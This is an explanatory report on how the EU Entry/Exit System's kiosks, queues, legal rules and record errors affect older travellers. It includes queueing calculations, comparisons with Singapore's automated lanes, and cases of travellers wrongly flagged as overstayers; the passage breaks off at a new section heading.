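Most of the delay affects everyone in the queue. A family of four at Palma waits as long as the pensioners behind them, and all of them may miss their flight. But the same three-hour wait can do more harm to an older person. She may be unable to stand that long, or may need a toilet and be afraid of losing her place. On an open apron in July, she is also at greater risk from the heat.

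The usual advice can also be harder for an older traveller to follow. Boland suggests travelling without checked luggage to reach passport control sooner, but someone with a bad hip would then have to move their case through the whole queue. Which? suggests telling staff when a flight is about to leave, but the traveller has to find a member of staff and persuade them. At Palma, two airport employees occasionally walked along parts of the queue and called people forward. Someone who is hard of hearing could easily miss this, and staff were inconsistent about whom they called.

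Travellers also get less help when the hall is crowded. A guard with several hundred people waiting has less time to straighten a traveller's fingers on the scanner, and the passenger behind her may be less willing to explain a screen after two hours of standing. Identity Week, a trade publication, reported complaints that border officials were "completely absent" at some points in the journey. The complaints fit what Boland saw at Palma, where nobody seemed to be in charge or told passengers what was happening, but they are not a staffing count.

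Missing the flight can also be worse for an older person. A traveller with a smartphone and a credit card can look for another seat while still in the queue, but someone without them has to find an airline desk. If the next free seat is five days away, the traveller needs five more nights in a hotel and possibly five more days of medication. According to Boland, insurance is unlikely to pay unless the policy covers departures missed because of border queues.

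### A queue for one guard

Queues can also form at airports where the kiosks work well. After the kiosk, a traveller passes either a staffed desk or an e-gate, according to IATA's *Aviation and the European Union’s Entry Exit System* (2026). At a hypothetical airport, 300 travellers an hour use the kiosks, and those who succeed go on through e-gates. Anyone with a problem goes to a single guard, who takes an average of two minutes per referral and so can handle 30 an hour.

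If referrals came exactly two minutes apart and took exactly two minutes each, nobody would have to wait. In reality, three people may turn up within a minute, and some cases take five minutes. When both arrivals and service times are random, the standard formula for the average wait is

average wait = (λ/μ) ÷ (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of referrals an hour and μ is the number the guard can handle in an hour. With a referral rate of 8%, λ is 24 and μ is 30. The wait is 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133 hours, or 8 minutes.

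| Share of travellers referred | Referrals an hour | Share of the guard's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8% | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 9% | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 9.5% | 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 10% or more | 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the referral rate from 8% to 9.5% adds only four or five referrals an hour but makes the wait nearly five times as long. At 8%, the guard has some free time to clear a backlog, but at 9.5% there is almost none, so one complicated case delays people for a long time afterwards. At 10% and above, referrals arrive at least as fast as the guard can deal with them, and the queue never settles at a stable length.

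A small change in who is travelling can push the queue past this point. Suppose the kiosks refer 25% of travellers over 75 and 6% of everyone else. If one traveller in ten is over 75, the overall referral rate is 7.9% and the average wait is under 8 minutes. If the share is one in five, as it might be at a popular off-season destination, the rate rises to 9.8% and the average wait to 98 minutes. If older travellers also need more explanation, and the average case takes three minutes instead of two, the guard can handle only 20 an hour and the queue keeps growing once the referral rate reaches 6.7%.

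At 9.5%, adding a second guard to the same queue would cut the average wait from 38 minutes to about half a minute. The wait would be short because each guard would be idle about half of the time, which looks wasteful to a manager trying to keep staff busy.

These are long-run averages, and a queue close to its limit takes many hours to reach them. An hour-long rush will usually end before the average wait reaches 98 minutes. But flights that arrive close together can bring more people than the guard can check. If the kiosks refer 15% of travellers for two hours, 90 people need the guard, who can check only 60. The other 30 are still waiting when the two hours end, and the last of them will wait about an hour.

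An airport could overlook this problem if it published only the average wait for all travellers. At a referral rate of 9.5%, a 38-minute wait for the people referred averages less than four minutes per kiosk user, because everyone else goes straight through. The average may therefore look good even when people who cannot use the kiosks wait a very long time.

### When a manual route is too slow to use

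The woman in Rome whose fingerprints failed five times could use the manual route only after the kiosk had failed, and the queue for it was very long. If the wait is longer than she can stand, or than the time left before her flight, the manual route is of no practical use to her.

Requiring travellers to fail at the kiosk before they can see a guard makes this worse. Someone who knows from her last trip that the scanner can't read her fingers may still have to queue for the kiosk, try several times and then join the back of the guard's queue. Letting her go straight to the guard would save her one wait and free the kiosk for someone else, without adding to the guard's work if she would have ended up there anyway. But if many people who could have used the kiosk also chose the guard, the single guard in the example would soon be overwhelmed, so an airport that offers the choice has to provide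 enough guards. The next section covers what the law requires.

The manual route can also lose staff when demand for it rises. A rush at the kiosks produces more referrals, but managers may move guards from the referral desk to the main line to keep most travellers moving. Some travellers may not know that the manual route exists, especially if signs direct every non-EU passport holder to the kiosks.

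An airport can test whether its manual route is usable by measuring the time between a failed kiosk session and the start of the guard's check. It should look at the longest waits as well as the average, since an average of ten minutes can include someone who waited an hour. It should also break the results down by age.

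## Staff, manual lanes and accessible design

The woman in Rome whose fingerprints failed five times could have benefited from a helper beside the kiosk or a shorter queue for an officer. A helper might have got a better scan by pressing her fingers flat, but if her fingertips were worn, only an officer could have resolved the problem. Airports and border authorities have other remedies, most of which also address only part of the problem.

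| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Floor staff beside the machines | Confusing instructions, badly placed passports and fingers | Worn fingerprints, and anything that needs a decision |
| Staffed lane open to anyone | Nearly any difficulty with a machine | Long waits if there are too few guards |
| Priority lane | Standing for a long time | People who do not look entitled to it, or do not ask |
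| Simpler screens | Reading, typing and unfamiliar languages | Handling the passport, camera and scanner |
| Longer time limits | Slow reading and slow movement | Not knowing what to do next |
| Audio and large text | Poor sight | Stiff hands, poor memory |
| Registration before travel | Pressure from the queue behind | Having no smartphone |
| Officer with a tablet | Standing, walking and reaching a fixed camera | Worn fingerprints |

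### Helpers and staffed lanes

ACI EUROPE's *The New Passenger Experience* (2026) describes how European airports combine machines with staff. It includes a 2024 survey that nearly 3,000 passengers at 21 airports filled in at the departure gate. 73% were confident with digital services, 15% used whatever suited them, 8% lacked confidence but liked to try, and 3% avoided such services. Older passengers were over-represented in the last two groups. The survey missed people who had given up on a booking or a permit form, so the share of would-be travellers who struggle is probably higher than 11%.

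The survey also gives a rough idea of how much more often older passengers deal with staff. At check-in, 39% of passengers over 75 went to a staffed desk, compared with 23% of all passengers. At the entrance to security, staff scanned the boarding card for 20% of the over-75s and 12% of all passengers. Some of these people may simply have preferred to deal with a person. But scanning a boarding card is much easier than registering at an EES kiosk, so border staff should expect more requests for help than this.

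Berlin Airport has floorwalkers, staff who move among its roughly 120 check-in kiosks and help anyone who is stuck. At Nice, hostesses stand by the e-gates that lead to security, and a notice tells passengers with reduced mobility to ask them for help. The hostesses then direct these passengers to a separate lane. ACI EUROPE reports that this makes access easier and keeps everyone moving, but gives no figures. Both examples come from areas run by the airport or airlines, not from the border.

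One measurement comes from Singapore, where travellers at the land checkpoints can show a QR code from an app instead of a passport. Officers help people on the spot, according to The Star's *Record 245 million travellers passed through Singapore’s checkpoints in 2025* (2026), and the authorities also stepped up their use of videos, signs and step-by-step posters. Among people travelling by car, use of the code rose from 68% in January 2025 to 69% in December, according to Tabla. This suggests that guidance alone will not get everyone to switch to a new system. It does not show that the officers' help was useless, since many drivers may have seen no reason to switch.

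A staffed lane helps in more situations than a floorwalker does, because the traveller does not have to work out what is wrong or explain it. Of the 918 passengers who described their passport check in ACI EUROPE's survey, about 52% had used an ordinary staffed lane, 42% an e-gate, 5% a lane for families and people who needed assistance, and 1% a fast track. Passengers rated the gates highly and complained about waits and rudeness at the booths. The 52% includes people whose nationality barred them from the gates, so it does not measure how many prefer a guard.

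ACI EUROPE advises airports to keep a manual alternative if they cannot guarantee help at a machine. Borders should provide both, because help cannot make a worn fingertip readable. Vienna Airport's self-service bag drops are a possible model, since staff can take over any counter when something goes wrong. A border desk built the same way could run as a kiosk in quiet periods and be staffed by a guard when referrals build up.

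Priority lanes shorten the wait, but passengers still go through the same check. ACI EUROPE wants border authorities to keep these lanes for older passengers, families and people with reduced mobility. Somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a fit-looking man with early dementia may not think to ask. Opening the lane to anyone avoids this problem but also attracts people who are just in a hurry.

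ACI EUROPE also recommends helpers at the e-gates, gates that fit wheelchairs and admit several people together, and EES kiosks that people with reduced mobility can use. However, it represents airports, which can hire helpers themselves but must ask the government for more guards because states run the border.

### Better screens, more time, and sound

Singapore has also simplified its arrival card, which nearly all travellers must complete online within the three days before they arrive. A new design introduced on 26 August 2026 added seven languages and automatic entry of passport details, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore Arrival Card refreshed, to feature 7 more languages and passport autofill* (2026). Automatic entry should prevent the mistyped passport numbers that can ruin a trip. It does not help people who cannot get online, and there are no published figures on whether more older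 people now complete the form.

Kiosk designers could borrow rules on time limits from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard that ACI EUROPE recommends for airport websites and apps. One way to meet the standard is to warn users before their time runs out and give them at least 20 seconds to ask for more with a simple action. Many banking websites already do this. A large "I need more time" button on a kiosk would delay other travellers only slightly. If one user in ten took an extra 30 seconds, the average session would be three seconds longer.

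ACI EUROPE also recommends adjustable height, voice commands and spoken text for check-in kiosks. Cash machines with a headphone socket have offered spoken instructions for years. Headphones would suit a border kiosk too, because a loudspeaker is hard to hear in a crowded hall and would let others hear questions about the traveller's money. For people with poor hearing, Nice Airport has run a telephone service since 2017 whose operators use sign language or transcribe speech. It is useful for planning a trip, but it operates in French and closes in the evenings and for most of the weekend. Nobody appears to have published a trial of audio or large text at an EES kiosk, so the case for them rests on experience with other machines.

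### Singapore's assisted lanes

Singapore has few staffed passport desks left. Automated lanes have replaced the manual counters at all major checkpoints, according to *Automated Immigration Clearance*, a page from the country's Immigration and Checkpoints Authority (ICA). Anyone aged six or over, including first-time visitors, can use the lanes without registering beforehand. ICA had expected 95% of arrivals at Changi Airport to use them by early 2024.

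Singapore's Special Assistance Lanes are wider automated lanes that let up to four people through together. They are for wheelchair users and families, including those with elderly members. ICA's *What are Special Assistance Lanes (SAL) and who can use them?* also mentions people who need special assistance. Singapore installed 58 of the lanes in 2023, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Questions on Efficiency, Accessibility and Security* (2024), and the minister said there that officers would be at hand to help. When the lanes were introduced, wheelchair users and family groups still had to use the manual counters, according to ICA.

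A wider lane like this would suit the man with dementia who needs his wife beside him at an e-gate. It would not help a woman who travels alone and cannot follow the instructions, because she needs an officer to notice her.

Singapore's lanes also require less of the traveller than an EES kiosk. They check the face or irises and take a fingerprint only if necessary, using the right thumb, which tends to scan better than the four fingers the EES uses. Foreign visitors leaving by air or sea do not have to scan their passports, one of the harder steps for people with shaky hands. Worn skin is still a problem, since an older ICA page, *Automated Lanes at the Passenger Halls*, warns that the scanners cannot accurately read faint, scarred, very wet or very dry prints. But because the lanes can use the face, irises or a thumbprint, they depend less on any one of them.

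The minister told parliament that automated lanes clear travellers up to 40% faster than manual counters. That figure is a best case for travellers in general, and there is no separate figure for older people or the assisted lanes. It is also unclear how long someone waits for an officer after a lane fails. Singapore's experience is good evidence that automation can accommodate wheelchairs and couples, but much weaker evidence about people who cannot use the machines at all.

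### Registering at home

The EU's Travel to Europe app lets travellers complete part of their registration at home instead of in the arrivals hall, but visa-free visitors still have to give their fingerprints at the border. So far the app works only for Sweden and Portugal. How much it helps people who don't have it depends on how the airport organises its queues.

The earlier example had 1,000 passengers, six guards and 70 seconds per check. In this version, 600 of the passengers have used the app, which cuts their checks to 35 seconds.

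| Arrangement | Wait for the last app user | Wait for the last person without the app |
|---|---|---|
| One queue for everyone | 2 hours 16 minutes | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Three guards for app users, three for the rest | 1 hour 57 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Four guards for app users, two for the rest | 1 hour 28 minutes | 3 hours 53 minutes |

If nobody had the app, the last person would wait 3 hours and 14 minutes. With a single queue, people without the app wait nearly an hour less because the passengers ahead of them take less time. If the airport assigns most of the guards to app users, everyone else waits longer than if the app did not exist. Managers may be tempted to do this because a fast lane encourages people to download the app.

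In the single queue, the app lets people who cannot use it reach the front sooner, but it does not make the check itself easier for them. A woman without a smartphone still has to register in full, with the same scanner and the same unfamiliar screen. She would gain more if a travel agent or library could register her in advance, or if the airport used the time saved to give her more help.

An officer with a tablet can help some travellers who cannot or do not use an app. The officer could go to a traveller who is sitting down, hold the camera at the right height and ask the questions aloud. In the EU's 2015 pilot, hand-held iris scanners took up to 20 seconds longer than fixed cameras. A similar delay would matter little to someone who would otherwise have to stand for an hour.

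### What border law requires

The *Schengen Borders Code* (2016) contains the rules for the European Union's external borders. Under Article 8c, states must design automated border control systems, "to the extent possible", so that everyone aged 12 or over can use them. The design must also fully respect human dignity. States that use these systems must provide "a sufficient number of staff" to help people with them.

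Read literally, Article 8c may not cover the kiosks that give older travellers the most trouble. The Code defines an automated border control system as a self-service system together with an e-gate. Travellers who register at a kiosk and then walk to a guard's desk don't use an e-gate, so there is arguably no duty to provide helpers for them. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2225* (2017), which added Article 8c to the Code, supports this reading because it lists self-service systems, e-gates and automated border control systems separately. A guard must supervise a stand-alone kiosk, but the stated purpose is to detect misuse. A court might well reject the literal reading, because lawmakers had no obvious reason to require helpers at one kind of kiosk and not the other. A traveller would still have to win that argument before a court considered how many helpers are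 enough.

The Code does not specify a number of staff. If 300 people an hour use the machines in a hall, three in ten need help, and each of those takes two minutes, helping them requires three hours of work every hour. Three helpers would never get a break, so four would be a sensible minimum. A government could reply that one is enough because most people manage in the end, and a judge would have little basis for assessing either claim. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) systems* has a section on human support at the e-gate that might serve as a benchmark, but guidelines do not bind states as the Code does. A case would be easiest to prove if a hall had gates and no staff at all.

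Article 7 forbids border guards to discriminate by age or disability during checks, and requires them to respect human dignity, particularly that of vulnerable people. It clearly covers a guard who mocks a slow traveller or refuses to help her because she is old, but it may not cover a scanner that fails older people more often, because the duty falls on the guards. A lawyer would probably also cite Article 4, which requires states themselves to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when they apply the Code. The Charter also prohibits discrimination by age and disability. To win, the traveller would probably have to show that the kiosks put older people at a particular disadvantage. She would need figures on referrals and waiting times by age, which governments do not publish. Even if she showed this, the state could argue that border security justifies the disadvantage.

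Remedies are also hard to find. The Code gives people who are refused entry a right of appeal, but a woman who fails at the kiosk, waits three hours and is then admitted has no refusal to appeal. If she missed a flight on the way home, she could sue the state for damages under general EU law. She would have to show that the rule was meant to give her rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it caused her loss. She could easily prove the loss, but a serious breach would be hard to prove because phrases such as "to the extent possible" give states so much discretion. She could also complain to the European Commission, which can choose whether to take the state to court but cannot award her compensation.

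Some less prominent rules in the European Union's code may be more useful at the border. If the border post has a private area, guards must check a visitor there when she asks. This could spare someone with worn fingertips from repeatedly failing a fingerprint scan in front of a queue. Article 8a provides that travellers "may" use a kiosk to register, while Article 8 makes checks by border guards the general rule. Together they give her a good argument for going straight to a guard. They don't entitle her to a short queue, since Article 15 requires staff "in sufficient numbers" but doesn't set a figure either.

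Air passengers have a firmer right under a separate law, Regulation 1107/2006. Airports in the EU must give disabled people and people with reduced mobility free assistance, including through immigration procedures. The regulation lists age as a possible cause of reduced mobility. Passengers should ask at least 48 hours ahead, usually through the airline. A woman with bad knees can have somebody take her to the guard's desk, but a passenger who walks easily and cannot follow a touchscreen has a much weaker claim, because the definition is based on mobility. The airport's assistant plays no part in deciding whether a passenger may enter the country.

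### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), whose rules took effect on 28 June 2025, is easier to enforce than Article 8c. EU countries must let consumers take a case to court or to a public authority, and let associations do so on their behalf or support them. An organisation for older people could therefore bring a case that no single traveller would pay for.

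The Act covers payment terminals. It also covers cash machines, ticket machines, check-in machines and information terminals if they are used to provide a listed service, such as passenger transport by air, rail, bus or water. A new check-in machine at Málaga therefore has to meet its requirements. Border control is not on the list, and a passport check does not fit the Act's definition of a service as an economic activity that people normally pay for.

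EES kiosks most likely fall outside the Act, because the airline sells the flight but the state runs the border check. The opposing argument is that the Act applies to interactive terminals used for "any part" of a passenger transport service, and nobody can complete an international flight without passing the border. A court would have to read "any part" very broadly to accept this argument.

Under EU procurement law, public authorities that buy equipment for people to use must normally include accessibility for disabled people, or design for all users, in the specification. This duty should cover border kiosks even if the Accessibility Act does not. Because it applies when the equipment is bought, it does little to help a traveller who is already at the kiosk.

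Even the terminals that the Act covers could take decades to improve. Countries may let operators keep self-service terminals that were already in use before 28 June 2025 until the end of their economic life, up to 20 years after they entered use. A check-in machine that started work in spring 2025 could lawfully stay until spring 2045, when the British woman of 78 will be about 97. ACI EUROPE notes in its guidance for airports that the Act does not specify whether the dates refer to purchase, installation or actual use.

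The Commission must report by June 2030 on how the Act is working and whether it should cover more products. Adding border kiosks would give travellers a clearer right, but a similar transition period would exempt most of the machines airports have just installed. The Act protects people with long-term impairments, so a traveller who sees, hears and moves well but has never used a touchscreen would have no rights of her own under it, though she would benefit from a better machine.

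### Rights to an offline route

Some countries have laws or rulings that protect people who cannot or will not deal with the government online. In 2024 the Brussels region adopted an ordinance that requires authorities to offer their procedures online. They must also keep alternatives such as a counter, a telephone line and post, unless keeping them would be a disproportionate burden. Associations challenged the ordinance in Belgium's Constitutional Court because they feared that authorities would use this exception to close their counters. A ruling on the exception does not apply to passport control, because the ordinance binds regional and local authorities, and Belgium's federal police check passports.

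In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, considered rules that made foreigners apply online for residence permits. It held that the government could require this only if it helped people who had difficulty and offered another route to anyone who, even with help, could not use the service because of its design or how it worked. A similar rule would be sensible for border kiosks, with a helper first and then a guard for anyone who still could not use the kiosk. But the ruling concerned residence permits, so a visitor at passport control could use it only as an analogy.

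Spain's law on administrative procedure, Law 39/2015, lets individuals choose whether to deal with public authorities electronically, unless a rule obliges them to do so. This may not help a British pensioner at the border in Málaga, because immigration procedures have their own rules and the general law only fills the gaps. It is also doubtful whether scanning fingerprints counts as communicating with an authority electronically.

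National laws like these would not guarantee a paper form for ETIAS either, because the EU regulation that creates the permit provides for applications through a website or app, and EU law takes precedence. An offline route, at the border or before it, would therefore require a change in EU law or a state choosing to offer more than the Code requires. States are free to offer more, since the preamble to the 2017 regulation lets them decide whether and how far to use kiosks and e-gates.

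### Cost and speed

Singapore's government makes a strong case against keeping many staffed desks. Automated lanes are faster, take up less space and need fewer officers, and the country's checkpoints handled a record 245 million travellers in 2025. According to Mothership (2026), officers who used to sit at counters now do other work, such as profiling travellers. Moving them back to desks would leave fewer officers for that work.

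Automation frees far more staff time than older travellers would use. If machines handle 95% of travellers, officers can spend much longer on each of the remaining 5% and still use less time in total than when they checked everyone. The saved time is lost to these travellers only if nearly all the freed officers move to other work and nobody remains to check the people the machines reject.

Floor staff are probably cheap compared with the rest of the operation. If a helper costs €30 an hour, an invented but plausible figure, four of them in a hall with 300 travellers an hour cost 40 cents per traveller. One missed flight, with a new ticket and several nights in a hotel, could easily cost €400, as much as providing helpers for a thousand travellers. The cost per traveller is higher at a small airport late at night, where one helper might serve ten people. Remote help could replace some of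 the staff needed there. Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport has replaced its staffed information counters with digital terminals, some of which connect passengers to an agent by telephone or video. One such agent could cover several quiet border halls and explain what is on a screen, but could not physically help a traveller position their fingers for a fingerprint scan.

Opponents of an open staffed lane can reasonably worry that people who could use the machines will fill it and slow it down. Most people will choose the gates if they are quick, and the passengers in ACI EUROPE's survey did like them, but slow gates will send travellers to the desk and lengthen the wait for those who have no alternative. Guards could reduce this problem by serving people whom a machine has rejected before those who simply prefer the desk. However, someone whose fingerprints never scan would then have to fail the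 scan again to get priority.

Border checks will probably still need helpers when a more digital generation grows old. ACI EUROPE expects reluctance to use technology to become less of a problem, but poor eyesight and difficulty taking in information quickly to matter more. It cites Eurostat's projection that people aged 80 and over will grow from 6.1% of the EU's population in 2024 to 15.3% by 2100. Better machines will reduce how much help each person in this age group needs, but the group will be much larger.

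## How a border decision is made, and how a wrong one is corrected

At the EU's external borders, the law gives an official the final decision. How much this protects the traveller depends on what the official looks at before deciding and whether the computer system then applies the decision.

### One guard and several gates

The European Union's Schengen Borders Code lets machines carry out most of a border check but not decide the outcome. Under Article 8b, a visitor already registered in the Entry/Exit System (EES) may use a self-service system if it can verify her passport's chip and compare the portrait on it with her face. The system may then search the databases, count the days she has stayed and handle the questions about her trip and money. A border guard receives the results and must either authorise the crossing or refer her for further checks.

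Referral is compulsory if the passport or registration does not meet these conditions, if the traveller appears to fail an entry condition, if the results cast doubt on her identity or suggest a threat, or "in the case of doubt". The supervising guard may also refer her for any other reason. A machine can therefore send a traveller to a person but has no power to refuse entry.

The supervising guard may have little control over who gets through. Article 8b sets no limit on the number of gates one guard may watch and no minimum time for looking at a result. If a guard supervises eight gates and each lets a traveller through every 24 seconds, which is within the range of crossing times in the EU's 2015 pilot, a new result arrives every three seconds. While the guard spends ten seconds on one doubtful photo, three other people cross. Article 8b does not specify what the guard must do to authorise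 each entry, so a state might set its gates to open unless the guard intervenes, in which case the guard would authorise most entries by doing nothing.

This is mainly a problem for security, since a traveller who gets through has nothing to complain about. For someone the gate rejects, the guard who takes the referral matters more. That guard deals with one person at a time and can ask questions, but starts from a warning on a screen while a queue waits. According to the preamble to the 2017 regulation, reproduced by EU Monitor, guards receive the machines' results so that they can take the appropriate decisions. If a guard simply accepts the warning, the decision is human in name only. It is hard to know how often this happens, because no EU body appears to publish how often guards overrule a warning.

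If guards take a traveller aside for a thorough second check, they must explain its purpose and procedure, normally in writing and in a language she understands. She may also ask for the guards' names or service numbers. Both rights help someone who is hard of hearing or who will need a relative to resolve any problems later.

### What a refusal has to contain

Under Article 14 of the Code, officials may refuse entry only through a decision that states the precise reasons. They have to fill in a standard form and hand it to the traveller, who acknowledges receipt on it. Article 4 requires them to decide each case individually. The official therefore has to identify an entry condition that the traveller fails to meet, and a rejection by the computer is not a lawful reason by itself.

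A state may also admit someone who does not meet an entry condition, for example on humanitarian grounds. A guard could admit a woman who has used up her 90 days and is arriving for her sister's funeral, but she has no right to demand this exception.

Anyone refused entry may appeal under national law, and must receive written details of where to find a representative. The refusal takes effect immediately and an appeal does not suspend it, so an older visitor would usually have to fly home and then conduct her case in a foreign legal system, probably in a foreign language. If she wins, long after her holiday was due to end, the state that refused her must correct her data. She may also get compensation if that country's law provides for it.

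Officials do not always follow the procedure, if one traveller's account is accurate. The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to Entry/Exit System glitch* (2026) describes Michelle, a British visitor to Portugal whom border officials classified as an overstayer and told she could not return to any Schengen country for 180 days. She insisted she had spent only 61 days in the area and had the passport stamps to prove it. By her account, the officials refused to listen, gave her no written notice and left her passport unmarked.

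A refusal of entry requires the Article 14 form, and the EU's directive on returns requires written reasons for an entry ban. Without either document, Michelle could not show what the officials had decided or on what grounds, which makes an appeal very difficult. Someone who is easily flustered, or who did not catch everything through the glass, would find it even harder to reconstruct the decision and its grounds.

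### What the refusal figures show

eu-LISA counted 19,985 refusals in the first quarter of 2026 under twelve grounds, and the figures for each ground add up exactly to the total. Seventeen people were refused for declining to give biometrics, 10 for an EES file and 7 for a border check.

None of the twelve grounds is a failed scan or a failed match. A guard who mistook a traveller wrongly rejected by the system for an impostor might have recorded the ground as a false travel document (142 cases) or the lack of a valid one (635). There is no sign in the figures that this happened, but a reader could not detect such a mistake from them.

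The 4,353 refusals of people who had apparently used up their days are more doubtful, because they date from the roll-out, when the automatic day count was unreliable. However, guards also had to check passport stamps during the first 180 days of the EES, so a careful guard could still reach the right answer. Michelle complains that the officials she met ignored her stamps.

eu-LISA reported 8,180 refusals in the last months of 2025, and the number rose as more crossing points joined the system. By the time the system was fully operational in April, it had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. If half of those crossings were arrivals, guards refused roughly one arrival in 1,000. The Connexion's *EES* gives a later European Commission total of 43,728 refusals since the launch, of which 8,739 concerned the length of stay.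 British citizens accounted for 191 refusals on all grounds in the first quarter, compared with 4,771 for Ukrainians.

An older British visitor is therefore very unlikely to be refused entry. But the figures give little information about other kinds of harm. They leave out people who missed a flight while queueing, people an airline turned away, and people who stayed at home. They also leave out anyone guards stopped on the way out, because that is not a refusal of entry.

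The share of refusals that courts or officials later overturned would be the closest thing to an error rate, but eu-LISA's quarterly statistics do not cover appeals. Even that share would leave out people who were wrongly refused but could not face appealing in a foreign country.

eu-LISA published no figures on overstayers for the first quarter because the day count was unreliable. For the period since 10 April, it is due to report them by nationality, age and sex. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a visitor whose exit is missing looks the same in the system as one who never left. If the number of overstayers over 75 rises, more of them may be staying too long, or the system may be losing more of their exits.

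### Fourteen days that become 124

Suppose the British woman of 78 enters Spain on 1 May 2026 and flies home on 14 May, but the EES does not record her exit. She returns on 1 September for another fortnight. The Code counts the days of entry and exit as days of stay, so the two versions of her summer look like this:

| | Days she spent in the area | Days according to the EES |
|---|---|---|
| May | 14 | 31 |
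| June | 0 | 30 |
| July | 0 | 31 |
| August | 0 | 31 |
| 1 September | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 124 |

The limit is 90 days in any 180-day period. Her record reached 90 days on 29 July, so from the next day the system showed her as an overstayer, although she had been home for eleven weeks.

If a machine calculates a stay of 124 days on 1 September, it must refer the traveller to a guard. Under Article 12, the authorities "may presume" that a visitor without a recorded exit has stayed too long, so the guard does not have to presume this. He might decide not to if, for instance, he knows that the airport she left from had trouble recording exits in May.

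If the guard does presume it, the traveller can rebut the presumption "by any means" with credible evidence. Article 12 gives transport tickets and proof of presence outside the area as examples. If she succeeds, the authorities must enter the date and place of her exit in the EES, so that the presumption does not arise again on her next trip. If she fails, she faces a refusal of entry, and someone already inside the area could face removal.

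Her boarding pass for 14 May is the obvious evidence, but a suspicious guard might object that it shows only that she checked in, not that she left. Proof that she was in Britain soon afterwards would help. A pharmacy receipt from 20 August shows only that she had left Spain by then, which is consistent with a stay of 112 days. A receipt from 15 May would be almost conclusive, as long as the EES shows no later entry.

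Before the EES, she would probably have had an exit stamp in her passport. Guards sometimes forgot stamps or left them illegible, but she could check the stamp before leaving the desk, and she would have it with her the next time she travelled. The Code now provides for stamps only in a few special cases, such as a breakdown that stops both the central system and its electronic back-ups from storing the crossing. Guards' general duty to check old stamps lapsed in April, shortly before her trip. When she leaves through an e-gate, she sees nothing that shows whether the system recorded her exit.

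A traveller who books flights and banks on her phone can often find proof while standing at the desk. The airline's confirmation is in her email, and her banking app lists what she bought at her local supermarket on 15 May. A traveller who does not bank online may have the same proof on a paper statement, but the statement is at home. If her son booked the flight, the confirmation is in his email.

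People with a printed boarding pass can show it without a charged phone or a working app. But most people throw boarding passes away after a holiday, and this woman had no reason to keep hers because nobody told her that her exit had not been recorded. The airline presumably has a record that she boarded, and a helpful guard could ask for it, but Article 12 does not require the guard to do so.

### Getting the record corrected

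The best-known real case is much like this example. *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* (Pasola, Which?, November 2026) reports that guards at Marseille airport stopped Moyes, a British novelist, on her way home from a five-day trip. She had spent 23 days in the area over six months, but the system had no record of her leaving Portugal in May. A senior officer warned her that she could face a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before sorting this out.

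Moyes had entered France a few days earlier, when her record should already have shown an overstay. Either the arrival check missed the warning or somebody disregarded it. Travellers therefore cannot assume that their records are correct just because a guard recently let them in.

EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) points out that there is no report of Moyes being fined or banned. Which? suggested that the airport might have paused EES checks during a long queue, or that EES data might not match older border records, but it did not establish the cause.

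Correcting the record was still expensive. According to Frommer's *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You*, Moyes hired an immigration lawyer, and the Portuguese authorities wanted a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of her exit, such as boarding cards. Article 12 accepts any credible evidence, so the demand for a certified copy seems stricter than the Code's approach at the border. Moyes, a successful novelist with a consumer organisation's support, can meet that demand, but someone on a state pension may decide that being able to return to Portugal does not justify the legal fees.

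Refusal figures leave out people who give up travelling after an error. One woman told Which? that her elderly parents were "utterly terrified" after the system failed to record their exits through Bilbao, and that they had decided not to travel to Europe again.

It is unclear how many travellers have been wrongly flagged as overstayers. In April, the Commission described EES data as reliable and able to detect overstayers systematically, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. By November, dozens of readers had contacted Which?, and Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) warned that errors could affect thousands of travellers. On 2 December, Rowland's *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (2026) reported further cases of travellers facing fines and entry bans.

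The government of Gibraltar received 895 emails from residents about registration problems, according to GBC's *895 reports of incorrect EES registrations received by Government* (2026). Many Gibraltarians cross into Spain often, so their experience may not be typical. The government also may not have verified each complaint.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. Suppose visitors made 26 million exits, half of the crossings registered by April. If the system missed one exit in a thousand, a hypothetical rate, about 26,000 stays would appear never to have ended. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the Dutch border police, acknowledges that such errors occur. Its *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* lists missing entries and exits and duplicate files among the possible faults, and warns that they can lead to a wrong day count or trouble at an e-gate.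 If a gate rejects an older traveller because she has a duplicate file, she may assume that it could not read her face or fingerprints.

The British Foreign Office tells travellers to raise an error with border officials at their next crossing and to be ready to show evidence, according to Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits*. This requires no lawyer or computer, and guards can correct the record. But the traveller has to make their case with a queue behind them and their holiday at risk.

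Under EU guidance, travellers can ask a country that uses the EES to show them their data and correct it. The Dutch border police advise applying to the country of the latest entry or exit, with a copy of the passport and evidence such as a ticket. For crossings at French borders, travellers can apply by post to either of two offices at the interior ministry in Paris, according to The Connexion's *Passport not stamped upon leaving France and no biometrics taken*. Few other places in this system let travellers resolve a digital problem by post.

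It is safer both to write to the authority in good time and to carry copies of the evidence on the next trip. Travellers can use the Commission's online calculator of remaining days to check for an error. The Dutch police warn that it can give a wrong result when the underlying record is wrong, but a wrong result is useful here because it reveals the mistake. People who are offline need someone to check for them, ideally soon after they get home, while they still have their boarding passes.

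A printed slip at the exit, with the date and place, would solve much of this. It would cost very little, and anyone could keep it in their passport.

### Screening before departure

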